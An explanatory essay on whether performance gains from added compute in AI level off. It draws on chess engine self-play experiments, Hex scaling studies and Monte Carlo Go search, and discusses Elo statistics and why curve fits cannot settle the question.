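# Do returns to compute in AI face a general ceiling, and can new algorithms remove it?

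## Compute, performance and the meaning of a ceiling

A scaling curve shows how a computer program's performance changes as it gets more computing power. In many AI systems the curve rises but flattens, because each doubling of computing power improves performance by less than the doubling before. The improvement may stop at some point, or it may only keep slowing down. The answer for one program on one task does not necessarily apply to AI systems in general.

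In October 2016 Andreas Strangmüller, writing as fastgm, reported a test of the chess program Komodo 9.3 in *Doubling of time control*, a thread on a computer-chess forum. He ran eight matches of 3,000 games between two copies of Komodo, one with twice the thinking time of the other, doubling both clocks from one match to the next. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* page lists the results. The copy with more time had 20 seconds on its clock in the first match and about 43 minutes in the eighth. It finished 144 rating points ahead in the first match, 133 in the second and 51 in the eighth. Extra time helped in every match, but the gain shrank with each doubling. The eight results do not show that further doublings would eventually reduce the gain to zero.

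### Training compute and inference compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a system uses. Training compute is used to make the system. For a language model (a program that predicts text, like the ones behind chatbots), training is a long process of adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference compute is used to run the finished system on a particular problem. A language model uses more when it writes out a longer chain of reasoning before answering, and a chess program uses more when it examines more positions before moving. Strangmüller varied only inference compute. Komodo stayed the same program throughout, and on a fixed processor, doubling the thinking time roughly doubles the number of operations.

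Compute used to train a model and compute used to run it are partly interchangeable. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and searches ahead at each move. For every tenfold increase in training compute, he could cut the compute used during play about fifteenfold and keep the same strength, until there was no search left to cut. He also found that the strength of any one trained network levels off as its search gets bigger, but a better-trained network can play better with the same amount of search. A claim that more compute no longer helps is therefore unclear unless it specifies which kind of compute.

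### Elo ratings

Strength in chess and Hex has no natural unit, so researchers use the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players predicts their score against each other. If a player takes a fraction p of the points from an opponent, counting a win as one point and a draw as half, then the gap between them is

gap = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% means no rating gap, 64% means a gap of about 100 Elo points, and 76% means about 200. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, equates a 400-point gap with odds of ten to one. In Strangmüller's first match, the copy with more time scored 69.6%, a gap of 144 points. In his last match, it scored 57.3%, a gap of 51 points.

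The scale is logarithmic, so it has no upper limit. Going from a 99% score to 99.9% is worth about 400 points, and so is going from 99.9% to 99.99%. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) emphasize this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. A win rate can't exceed 100%, but in a game without draws a program's strength may keep growing, so the program can seem close to its limit when measured by win rate but far from it when measured in points.

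The scale is also entirely relative, and it depends on the conditions of play. *Useful data*, published by the team behind the free chess program Stockfish, reports that with identical clocks, version 17 beats version 14 by 164 points when the games start from one collection of openings and by 72 points when they start from another.

### Three shapes of curve

Suppose a program has some starting amount of compute C₀ and gets more, up to C. The number of doublings is n = log₂(C/C₀). Its rating gain R might then follow any of these:

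- Logarithmic: R = b · n. Every doubling adds the same number of points.
- Log-log: R = a · ln(1 + n/m). This is a logarithm of a logarithm, since n is already one. Each doubling adds less than the last, but the total passes any level one cares to name if the doublings go on long enough.
- Levelling off: R = K · (1 − (C/C₀)^−α). This is a power law with a constant term. Each doubling closes a fixed share of the distance that remains to K, and no amount of compute gets past K.

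The table uses made-up constants (b = 100; a = 457 and m = 4; K = 667 and α = 0.2345), chosen so that the last two columns agree early on.

| Doublings | Compute | Logarithmic | Log-log | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 100 | 102 | 100 |
| 2 | 4× | 200 | 185 | 185 |
| 3 | 8× | 300 | 256 | 257 |
| 4 | 16× | 400 | 317 | 319 |
| 5 | 32× | 500 | 371 | 371 |
| 6 | 64× | 600 | 419 | 415 |
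| 8 | 256× | 800 | 502 | 485 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 1,000 | 573 | 536 |
| 20 | about 1 million× | 2,000 | 819 | 641 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion× | 4,000 | 1,096 | 666 |

Diminishing returns means that each further doubling of compute adds less than the last, as in the second and third curves. (An economist would say that the first curve has them too, since each equal gain takes twice as much compute as the one before, but counting per doubling is more useful when budgets themselves grow by doubling.) A ceiling, or asymptote, is a level that the curve approaches but does not pass, however much compute is added. Only the third curve has one, so diminishing returns do not prove that there is a ceiling.

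Playing strength in games often rises with the logarithm of compute. Jones found that Hex players gained about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute, or 150 per doubling, until they reached perfect play. Neumann and Gros, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, again up to optimal play. For chess, Thompson and colleagues, in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), found a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase. But their figure comes from comparing different programs built between 1957 and 2019, so it includes the effect of better algorithms as well as faster machines and doesn't show how any one method scales.

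Jones describes a toy model, which he credits to Paul Christiano, that produces the logarithmic shape exactly. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with k times its opponent's compute therefore wins with probability k/(k + 1). Under the Elo formula, this is a gap of 400 · log₁₀(k), or 120 points for every doubling of compute, with no upper limit. Real Hex behaves somewhat like this, as if players were sampling strategies and keeping the best one, but Jones cautions that the resemblance may be a coincidence. Unlike the toy model, real Hex has a ceiling, because a perfect player cannot improve.

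The levelling-off curve has a close relative in the sigmoid, or S-curve, which is the usual shape for test scores:

score = S / (1 + (C/C_mid)^−k)

Here S is the top score and C_mid is the amount of compute at which the system gets half of it. Scores start near zero, climb steeply and flatten out. Once C is well above C_mid, the formula is nearly S · (1 − (C/C_mid)^−k), which is the third curve, so a sigmoid levels off in the same way after a slow start.

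### Why a short stretch of data does not settle the shape

Over the first five doublings in the table, a 32-fold range of compute, the log-log and levelling-off columns never differ by more than two points. In one of the Stockfish team's tests, a match of nearly 26,000 games still left an uncertainty of more than two points either way. A tester with data from only those five doublings therefore could not tell whether the program would level off at 667 or pass 1,000 given enough time.

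The same problem arises with real data. Work on language models usually tracks loss, the average error of the model's predictions, so a ceiling on performance appears as a floor under the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), two formulas describe the same 117 training runs on program code. One has a floor of about 0.22 and misses the data by 1.03% on average. The other has no floor, so its loss goes to zero in the limit, and it misses by 0.82%. The second fits slightly better, but a difference of 0.21 percentage points within the range of the data is weak evidence about the loss in the limit.

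Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how much the extrapolations of almost equally good fits can differ. They fitted a power law plus a constant to an artificial set of results and considered every such curve whose error was within 1% of the lowest possible. When extended to 300 times the compute range of the data, two of these curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they predicted was needed to reach a given loss. They also compared fits to four real series of training runs from published work, using only fits at least as good as the one a standard fitting routine returns. The predictions from these fits differed by factors of 14 to 146, though part of the difference arises because the routine stops short of the best fit, not because the data are ambiguous.

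Data over a longer range makes a ceiling easier to detect. In *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026), programs accumulate rules in domains such as arithmetic and lists. On short runs, the levelling-off term could not be determined, and the levelling-off curve was effectively a plain power law. On runs of at least 200 rounds, the levelling-off curve fitted best in all five cases. These are toy systems, and the horizontal axis is rounds rather than compute, but they illustrate the statistical point that the evidence for a ceiling lies mostly in the part of the curve close to it.

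The difference also matters over finite periods. Suppose one developer's compute doubles every year and another's doubles twice a year. On the logarithmic curve in the table, the second developer's lead grows by 100 points a year. On the levelling-off curve, the lead peaks near 167 points after about four years and then shrinks towards zero, because both developers are approaching the same ceiling. On the log-log curve, the lead rises towards 457 · ln 2, or about 317 points, and stays there. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the log-log curve is the borderline case. Among unbounded measures with reasonably regular growth, the lead vanishes only for those that grow more slowly than log log C.

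### Four reasons for a curve to flatten

A task limit is a ceiling set by the problem itself. In noughts and crosses, for example, a supercomputer would play no better than a child who has learned never to lose.

A measure limit is a ceiling in the scale rather than in the ability it measures. A good speller and a professional proofreader both get twenty out of twenty on a school spelling test, so the test doesn't show the proofreader's greater skill. Measures can also understate a gain without hiding it completely. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, another thread on the computer-chess forum, testers argued that part of the fall in gain per doubling in chess comes from the growing share of draws rather than from a matching slowdown in how much the quality of play improves.

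A method limit comes from the algorithm or its data, and a different method could exceed it. Someone who types with two fingers gets faster with practice up to a certain speed, then stays there for years. A touch typist exceeds that speed with the same hands and keyboard. A Go program can reach a similar limit.

A practical plateau is a stretch where more compute brings no measurable gain at any affordable budget, whether or not a true ceiling exists. Suppose a runner trains an extra hour a week for a season and records no faster times. The runner may have reached a bodily limit, improved too little for the stopwatch to register, or needed three times the extra hours, and the times alone don't show which. In a March 2026 forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Uri Blass claimed that top chess programs now gain almost nothing from doubled speed, where they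 once gained about 70 points. Another member disputed this. If Blass is right, these programs have reached a plateau, but the cause could be the game, the rating scale or the programs themselves.

Kai Laskos had estimated from Strangmüller's data that doublings would stop helping Komodo at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800. In November 2020, later in the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, he withdrew his general statements about a "limiting Elo" because the figure depends on the openings, the pool of opponents and how the rating formula treats draws. He added that a flawless program might even rate below some flawed ones if they were better at luring weaker opponents into mistakes.

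### What a general ceiling would have to be

Let P(m, C) be the performance of method m with compute C on some task. The ceiling of one method is the level that P(m, C) approaches as C grows while m stays fixed. A general ceiling is a limit on what *any* method can do with more compute, so it must hold when both m and C can vary.

Even if every method levels off somewhere, it does not follow that there is a general ceiling, because each new method might level off higher than the last, without end. A general ceiling would be a single level that no method could exceed. The curve measured in Komodo's eight matches describes only one program, so it is not direct evidence about whether every method levels off or whether a general ceiling exists.

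A general ceiling on a single task can also be real but uninteresting, as in noughts and crosses. To matter for AI as a whole, a ceiling would have to be lower than the best performance the task permits, be more than an artefact of the scoring, and hold across a wide range of tasks.

Shortages of chips, electricity or money are different from a ceiling on returns to compute. They limit how much compute developers can use, but they don't change the curve that relates compute to performance. Fogelson and colleagues note, for instance, that computing budgets can keep growing exponentially only while revenue grows fast enough to pay for them. If the money ran out, progress from added compute might stop completely even though the curve was still rising.

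## Chess engines and the shrinking gain from deeper search

A chess engine is the part of a chess program that chooses the moves. It works through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, to some depth. An evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side is better off, then scores each final position. The engine works back from those scores, assuming that each side picks its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best result it can force. It searches first to a depth of one ply (one move by one player), then two, then three, until its time runs out, so more compute lets it search deeper. Deeper search helps because the evaluation is only an estimate, and each extra ply replaces some of the estimating with calculation.

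Depth is expensive, though. White has 20 legal moves at the start and both sides usually have more later on. A program that examined every line would stall at about 8 or 10 plies even at millions of positions a second, according to the Stockfish team's FAQ. Real engines skip lines that look bad, which programmers call pruning, and search the important ones more deeply. If each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by b, a search of N positions reaches depth

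d = log N / log b

In the brute-force programs of the 1980s, b was around five or six, so doubling the speed added about 0.4 of a ply. In Stockfish 15.1, b falls to about 1.5 in deep searches, and a doubling adds about 1.7 plies. Each of these plies covers far fewer moves, since the engine discards more than 90% of them. As long as b stays constant, a fixed rating gain per ply is also a fixed gain per doubling, which is the logarithmic curve.

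### Self-play from Belle to Fritz

The first experiments seemed to show such a curve. In 1982 Ken Thompson had his chess machine Belle, then the computer world champion, play against itself, with one copy searching one ply deeper than the other. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000), which reviews all the early tests, reports that the deeper copy gained an average of 246 Elo points per ply at depths of 3 to 8. A second Belle experiment, at depths of 4 to 9, gave 217 points per ply. Other researchers got between 195 and 232 with their own programs. Mysliwietz varied the number of processors instead of the depth, and his program Zugzwang gained 109 points per doubling of speed, with no decline over nine doublings.

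Nearly everyone had expected each increase in search depth to help less than the last. Junghanns and colleagues investigated the puzzle in 1997 with their program The Turk, whose deeper-searching copies scored better from six plies onwards. They argued that returns were still diminishing, but that the programs' high error rate and the unusual length of self-play games hid the effect. An engine that errs on one move in a hundred has almost an even chance of making at least one mistake in a 65-move game. A slightly more accurate opponent therefore still has plenty of mistakes to exploit, and its score barely falls as the difference in accuracy shrinks.

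Heinz was not convinced, because he thought nobody had played enough games. Thompson's matches were 20 games long. By Heinz's formula for the margin of error, a 76% score over 20 games (a gap of about 200 rating points) is compatible with a true gap from about 50 to 500. A decline from 250 points per ply to 150 could easily go unnoticed.

He played 17,150 games between two copies of Fritz 6, a leading commercial engine. In 2,500 of them, both copies searched to 8 plies to check the openings, and White scored 51.4%. The other 14,650 games made up seven matches in which one copy searched one ply deeper than the other. The last column of the table shows wins divided by losses.

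| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Elo gap | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 4.2 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 5.6 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 4.4 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 | 4.0 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 | 4.1 |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 | 3.8 |
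| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 | 3.0 |

For each match, Heinz calculated a 95% range for the difference between the two copies' chances of winning. The ranges for the first two matches start at 0.397 or higher, and those for the last four end at 0.369 or lower. The two groups don't overlap, so the gain per ply can't have been the same throughout. How fast it falls is less certain, because the results still allow a constant gain from 5 to 8 plies and a smaller constant gain from 8 to 12, although Heinz thought this very unlikely.

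The decline looks a bit odd beside the results of a different kind of test. Hyatt and Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies and counted how often an extra ply changed its preferred move. At depths of 9 to 14 plies, the rate stayed at around 15% to 17%. Heinz's engine, DarkThought, still changed its move about 15% of the time at 16 plies. If Fritz behaved similarly, deeper search kept changing its moves at a steady rate, but those changes affected the result less and less.

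### Gain per doubling in Stockfish 8 and Houdini 3

Twenty years later, engines were searching millions of positions per move. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hippke (2021) played the 2016 engine Stockfish 8 against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, then repeated this at shorter times, halving the time twelve times in all. The engine's rating fell from 3,302 at 17.5 million positions per move to 1,903 at about 4,000. For comparison, he added someone else's figures for Houdini 3, an older engine.

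| Positions per move | Stockfish 8 gain | Houdini 3 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 → 4,000 | | 303 |
| 4,000 → 8,000 | 335 | 280 |
| 8,000 → 16,000 | 201 | 237 |
| 16,000 → 32,000 | 277 | 208 |
| 32,000 → 64,000 | 86 | 179 |
| 64,000 → 128,000 | 175 | 156 |
| 128,000 → 256,000 | 53 | 136 |
| 256,000 → 512,000 | 67 | 134 |
| 512,000 → 1 million | 108 | 115 |
| 1 → 2 million | 35 | 93 |
| 2 → 4 million | 28 | 79 |
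| 4 → 9 million | 20 | |
| 9 → 17 million | 14 | |

(The Stockfish counts are a few per cent higher than the round numbers.)

The popular rule of thumb that a doubling is worth 70 points holds only somewhere in the middle of the range. The gains also shrink differently for the two engines. Going from 2 to 4 million positions per move still gained Houdini 79 points, but Stockfish only 28. This may be because Stockfish's developers have to test each change over thousands of very fast games, as Hippke noted in the comments, which gives them some incentive to tune the engine for a few million positions per move. If so, the curve partly reflects that tuning.

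The Stockfish column is least reliable at the top end, which matters most for the question of a ceiling. The 14-point gain there comes from only 100 games. Even if 80 of those were draws, luck alone could move the result by 30 points in either direction. In an older test by the Stockfish team, one copy of the engine had eight times as long as the other, or very roughly 17 million positions per move against 2 million. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, a gap of 218 points. Hippke's last three doublings cover about the same range but add up to 62 points. The versions and openings may well have differed, but a discrepancy that large is a good reason not to rely on his last few numbers.

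### What a fitted curve can show about the far end

In the follow-up post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) drew a log-log curve through the Stockfish and Houdini data and remarked that the gain approaches zero as compute grows. The gain from each doubling does approach zero on this curve, but the total has no ceiling, whatever the constants. A levelling-off curve always has a ceiling, so the choice of formula determines in advance whether the extrapolation has one.

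Komodo's eight doublings, which add up to 766 points, make a good test case. In the *Doubling of time control* thread a member called Ajedrecista fitted an S-shaped curve to them. When he let the top score be 100%, which puts no limit on the rating, the curve overshot the last total by 195 points. When he lowered the top score to 99.31%, which caps the rating gain at 863 points, it came within 20 points everywhere. This looks like evidence for a ceiling. But two of the formulas from the first section fit about as well, with constants chosen by trial and error:

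| Curve | Largest miss over the eight doublings | Gain after 12 doublings | Gain after 20 doublings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajedrecista's S-curve | 20 | 856 | 863 | 863 |
| Levelling off (K = 1,140; each doubling closes 13% of the remaining distance) | 11 | 926 | 1,070 | 1,140 |
| Log-log (a = 706; m = 4) | 14 | 979 | 1,265 | none |

The levelling-off curve fits slightly better than the log-log one, but its ceiling is nearly 300 points higher than Ajedrecista's. Each of the eight totals also includes the accumulated error of every earlier match. Four more doublings would separate the three curves by enough to measure, but the longer clock in the last match was already 43 minutes, so they would require clocks of over eleven hours.

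### Draws and self-play

Part of the decline comes from the way Elo treats draws. From ordinary openings, top engines now draw close to 100% of their games against equals. The Stockfish team gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better, but its 58.5% score converts to a lead of only 60 Elo points. The chess programmer H. G. Muller gave a more extreme case in the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*. If an engine draws 90% of its games, wins 9.9% and loses 0.1%, the formula gives it a lead of about 34 points, even though it wins 99% of the games that aren't drawn.

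More thinking time leads to more draws, so all rating gaps shrink in longer games. In the thread *NNUE at LTC*, Henk Drost compared Stockfish 11 with a weaker engine, Ethereal, on one rating list. The gap was 253 points in one-minute games and 170 in one-hour games. He suggested measuring how much extra time the weaker engine needs to match the stronger one, because the number of draws doesn't change what an even score means.

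Draws can't be the whole explanation, however, because the advantage also shrank in Heinz's results when draws are ignored. Fritz's ratio of wins to losses fell from 5.6 when it searched 7 plies against 6 to 3.0 when it searched 12 against 11. Converted to points by the Elo formula, its advantage in decisive games fell by a little over a third, from about 300 to about 190, while the ordinary Elo gap halved. So draws exaggerated a real decline in Fritz at those depths. It is harder to say whether the same holds for today's engines. One participant in the thread *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches* thought that the ratio of wins to losses may even *increase* with more time. Another gave Stockfish ten times as long as its copy and got 3 wins, 37 draws and no losses, which is too few decisive games to estimate a ratio.

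Self-play, by contrast, makes gains look too large. Hippke reported that Stockfish improved by 631 points between versions 3 and 13 in its developers' tests of one version against another, but by only 379 on a rating list with many different engines. This is probably because two copies of one program evaluate positions in similar ways. The stronger copy finds everything its opponent finds and a little more, and it rarely meets a plan that its own evaluation misjudges. The early figures of 200 points per ply, the Stockfish 8 and Houdini columns and Komodo's eight matches all come from self-play. The pattern of gains they show may be about right, but the number of points is probably too high for play against other opponents.

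### New engines on old machines, and the reverse

The comparisons so far keep the engine fixed and vary the compute. Several people have instead varied the engine. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated that a 100 MHz home computer from 1994 was fast enough for Stockfish 8 to match Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. With better speed measurements, he later moved the date to 1997, about nine years before PCs running the programs of their time reached that level. He estimated that better software had the same effect as 100 to 1,000 times more compute.

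Christiano (2021) pointed out in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that a factor like this mixes two effects. New software may be better on any machine, or it may only suit the bigger machines people now own. To separate the two, he proposed running a new engine on old hardware and an old engine on new hardware, and he offered prizes of up to $10,000.

Hippke did the second experiment with Rebel 6, a strong engine of the mid-1990s. On a modern machine it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and won none. From this he put Rebel's modern rating at 2,689, against 2,415 on a PC of its own day. About 200 times as much compute had gained it 274 points, or 36 per doubling. For an even match Rebel needed 21 seconds per move and Stockfish 0.026 seconds, a factor of 800. That factor is a compute multiplier, meaning how many times more compute an old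 method needs to match a new one. (The 2,415 and the rating he used for Stockfish come from different lists, so the 274 is rough. The 800 doesn't depend on the lists.)

These numbers divide the gain between hardware and software, but the split varies. Rebel on its old PC and Stockfish 13 on a modern one, about 25 years apart, differ by 1,215 points. New hardware closes 274 points of that gap, or 23%, and software accounts for the other 77%. In the eight years between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, hardware became about 8 times faster, which gave the old version 189 of the 379 points it lacked, so Hippke attributed half the gain to each. If the total is instead the 631 points from self-play, hardware's share drops to 30%. He concluded that no fixed percentage is right. An old engine gains less from each further doubling of speed, so hardware can close a smaller part of the gap over a longer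 period.

### Evaluation by neural network

Programmers used to write the evaluation function by hand, with points for pieces, king safety and so on. In September 2020, Stockfish 12 added a small neural network trained to evaluate positions. Doggers reported the gain on Chess.com in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. In very fast games, the Stockfish team measured a larger gain of 174 to 217 Elo points over version 11, depending on the openings. The three previous releases had added about 120 to 145 points combined. Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handwritten evaluation completely in 2024.

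Better evaluation seems to leave less for search to correct. In the Stockfish team's tests, a 20% time advantage was worth 33 to 38 Elo points to Stockfish 7 and about 25 to Stockfish 15. In 1990, the chess machine Hitech gained 195 points per extra ply of search, while a version with much of its chess knowledge removed gained 232. A neural engine from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gained 137 points when its search grew from 10,000 to 100,000 steps per move, while a much smaller network trained to imitate it gained 176. The last two comparisons have wide margins of error, but in all three the engine with the weaker evaluation gained more from extra search. An engine can therefore improve at every level of compute while its Elo gain per doubling declines faster.

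That neural engine was rated 1,658 on evaluation alone, when it played the move its network preferred without searching, and 3,251 with the deepest search. Increasing the search to 10,000 steps accounted for the first 1,456 points of that gain.

Neural evaluation is only worth using on fast enough hardware. In Hippke's 2020 tests, Leela Chess Zero, which is built around a large network, did worse than Stockfish 8 on slow machines and needed about twice the compute to reach 3,000 points. He thought it scaled slightly better on fast machines. Training the networks also takes compute. The developers of Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored. Some of what looks like better software is therefore the result of compute used earlier to train the evaluation. Hippke counted all of the neural gain as software,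 but a commenter on Christiano's post objected to the whole comparison, arguing that most of that gain came from new hardware that made such networks practical.

### Ceiling or diminishing returns

Stockfish's developers still measure gains from new versions, although some recent ratings make it look as if the engine has reached a limit. Computer Chess Index (2026), an independent list, rates every version on the same processor and from the same openings. Version 18 is 521 points above version 8 in 8-second games and 348 points above it in one-minute games. Versions 17.1 and 18 have the same one-minute rating, 3,627, and version 17 is only 10 points behind, although the developers measured a gain of up to 46 points from 17 to 18. Stockfish 19 added up to 44 more in their tests.

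The choice of openings probably explains much of the disagreement. The Stockfish team played version 17 against version 14, giving the older version increasing amounts of time while version 17 always had one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move. With the same engines, clocks and processors, increasing version 14's time from four minutes to eight gained it 12 points from ordinary openings and 42 from openings that give one side a clear advantage. Someone who had tested only ordinary openings might have concluded that the engine was close to its limit, since at that rate the gain from another doubling or two would be too small to distinguish from chance. This practical plateau comes from the measure, because two very good players starting from a level position will nearly always draw.

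The older version gains less from extra time in longer games. It gained about 60 points per doubling of its time from the lopsided openings when version 17 had 10 seconds on its clock, and about 40 when version 17 had a minute. But the gain per doubling did not fall further over the doublings from one minute to eight.

The compute multiplier between the two versions also rose as the games got longer. Version 14 needed about 6 times as long to draw level in the 10-second games, and the team gives a factor of 16 for the one-minute games. The 16 must be an extrapolation, because the published matches stop at 8 times, where version 14 was still 46 points behind from the lopsided openings. Even so, that result already puts the multiplier above 8. If all engines were close to the same ceiling, the older version should have needed a smaller multiple of time to catch up in longer games, but it needed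 a larger one.

Chess has a ceiling, since nobody can improve on perfect play. Experiments have found diminishing returns from deeper search below that ceiling, and the evidence is firm for Fritz at 5 to 12 plies but noisier for later engines. None of the experiments shows where the ceiling is, or that Stockfish's method would level off before reaching it.

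## Monte Carlo Go and a plateau caused by the method

The chess experiments did not show whether any engine was close to the limit of its method. Go programs from around 2010 are a clearer case, because researchers could trace much of their plateau to one part of the method, and later programs that replaced that part were far stronger.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. The full game uses a 19×19 board, but researchers often use 9×9 because the games are shorter. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it (its liberties). A group that surrounds two separate empty points (eyes) can never be captured. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White usually gets a bonus that includes half a point, which prevents the draws that distort ratings in chess.

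The method used for chess worked badly in Go. Go has far more legal moves per turn, and nobody could write a quick formula for who is ahead, because the value of a stone depends on whether its group will survive. Monte Carlo programs instead estimate who is ahead by finishing the game many times with quick, semi-random moves and counting how often each side wins. Each simulated finish is called a playout.

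The simplest such programs ran playouts for every legal move and chose the move with the best average result. *Monte Carlo Go Has a Way to Go* (Yoshimoto, Yoshizoe and colleagues, 2006) tested this method on the 9×9 board with up to 2.56 million playouts per move. In each match, one copy of the program had four times as many playouts as the other. Its advantage shrank with each increase in playouts, and in the improved versions of the program its score fell to around 55%. The method has a true ceiling because, even with unlimited playouts, it would always pick the move that does best when both sides continue semi-randomly, which may be a poor move against a good player.

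### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search adds a memory. The program stores a tree of positions, which at first contains only the current one. For each position it records how many simulations have passed through it and how many of them ended in a win. Each simulation then goes as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the stored tree downwards and picks the most promising move for whichever player is to move.
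2. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds it.
3. It finishes the game from there with a playout.
4. It adds the result to the record of every position it passed through.

The program repeats this thousands of times and then plays the move it has simulated most often.

"Most promising" has to balance moves that have done well against moves that have had few chances. The standard version, called UCT, comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). In the form that Go programmers adapted, it gives each move the score

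score = w/n + √(2 ln N / n)

Here n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, w is the number of those that the player to move won, and N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position. Suppose N is 100. A move with 36 wins in 60 tries scores 0.60 + 0.39 = 0.99, and a move with 4 wins in 10 tries scores 0.40 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the second move gets the next simulation. If it keeps losing, its bonus shrinks and the search goes back to the first move.

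The search therefore goes deepest along the lines that look best for both sides. If a move has a strong reply, the program chooses that reply in more and more simulations, and the move's average falls. The program works out good play inside the tree much as a chess engine does, but it still relies on the playouts beyond the tree's edge.

### Gain per doubling in Go and Havannah

Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, measured how much MoGo, one of the leading programs of the time, improved with more simulations. Two copies of MoGo played against each other, one running twice as many simulations per move as the other. The Elo columns show the scores converted with the formula from the first section.

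| Simulations per move | 9×9 score | Elo gain | 19×19 score | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 v 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 8,000 v 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 v 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 512,000 v 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

With the fewest simulations (first row), doubling the number improved play two and a half times as much on the large board as on the small one. With the most (last row), doubling helped slightly less on the large board than on the small one. The game itself can't explain the drop on 19×19, because programs still had plenty of room to improve. In 2010, professionals still easily beat the best programs on the full board.

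The same team found a similar decline in Havannah, a board game in which players try to form chains of certain shapes. They tried two kinds of playout, a fast one and a slower one that gave better play in practice.

| Simulations per move | Score, fast playouts | Elo gain | Score, slow playouts | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 v 50 | 68.6% | 136 | 63.3% | 95 |
| 1,000 v 500 | 63.6% | 97 | 57.4% | 52 |
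| 2,000 v 1,000 | 59.0% | 63 | 56.4% | 45 |
| 4,000 v 2,000 | 53.9% | 27 | 53.2% | 23 |
| 10,000 v 5,000 | 55.2% | 36 | 52.0% | 14 |
| 20,000 v 10,000 | 54.9% | 34 | | |

The last score for slow playouts is 52.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. This is just over one standard deviation above 50%, so it is consistent with no gain. With fast playouts, the gain seems to stop falling at around 30 points, although those scores are about as uncertain.

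On their own, these results show diminishing returns but not yet a plateau. MoGo still gained 60 points from its last doubling on the full board. But Bourki and colleagues note that programs usually ran more simulations in real games than in published experiments, so tournament gains were probably smaller than those in the tables.

### An opponent of another kind

Both tables come from self-play, which tends to hide weaknesses that the two copies share, as it does in chess. A different kind of opponent might expose them. The usual choice was GnuGo, a free program that relied mainly on handwritten Go knowledge. Cook (2009) wrote in *using MPI for gnugo*, a post to the GnuGo developers' mailing list, that having a traditional program around "kept the MCTS programs honest".

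In October 2009 the programmer Hideki Kato reported on another mailing list that his own tree-search program reached a plateau against GnuGo as he increased the number of simulations. Bourki and colleagues cite this as evidence of a limit, but they don't give the score at which it stopped rising. GnuGo was much weaker than the best Monte Carlo programs, and if Kato's program was already winning nearly every game, its win rate would have flattened because it was close to 100%. Another study tested up to 524,288 simulations against a mixture of opponents and found that the rating gains kept shrinking but had not stopped.

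Test positions avoid the problem, because a position with a known answer doesn't need an opponent.

### Why playouts misjudge capturing races

Bourki and colleagues used positions with a capturing race, or semeai, in which two neighbouring groups are each trying to capture the other and neither can get two eyes. Usually the group with more liberties wins, and if it has enough of a lead, its owner can ignore the race and play elsewhere. Even beginners learn to count liberties. In a playout, though, both sides move semi-randomly, so the group that is behind sometimes wins anyway, which makes a race that is already over look undecided.

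In one of the positions, Black had two more liberties than White and had already won the race, so the good moves were all elsewhere on the board. MoGo chose one of them 100% of the time with 1,000 simulations per move, but only 58% of the time with 30,000. Otherwise, it wasted its turn by adding a stone to the race.

More simulations can't correct this kind of error when it comes from the playouts. Suppose the playouts from some position are wrong by b on average, and N playouts give an estimate of the chance of winning. The typical error of that estimate is

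error = √(b² + σ²/N)

where σ is the spread of individual results, about 0.5 for an even game. Statisticians call b the bias. If b is 0.1, the error is 0.112 after 100 playouts and 0.1001 after 10,000. After a million it is still 0.1. The random part has gone, but the bias is as large as before.

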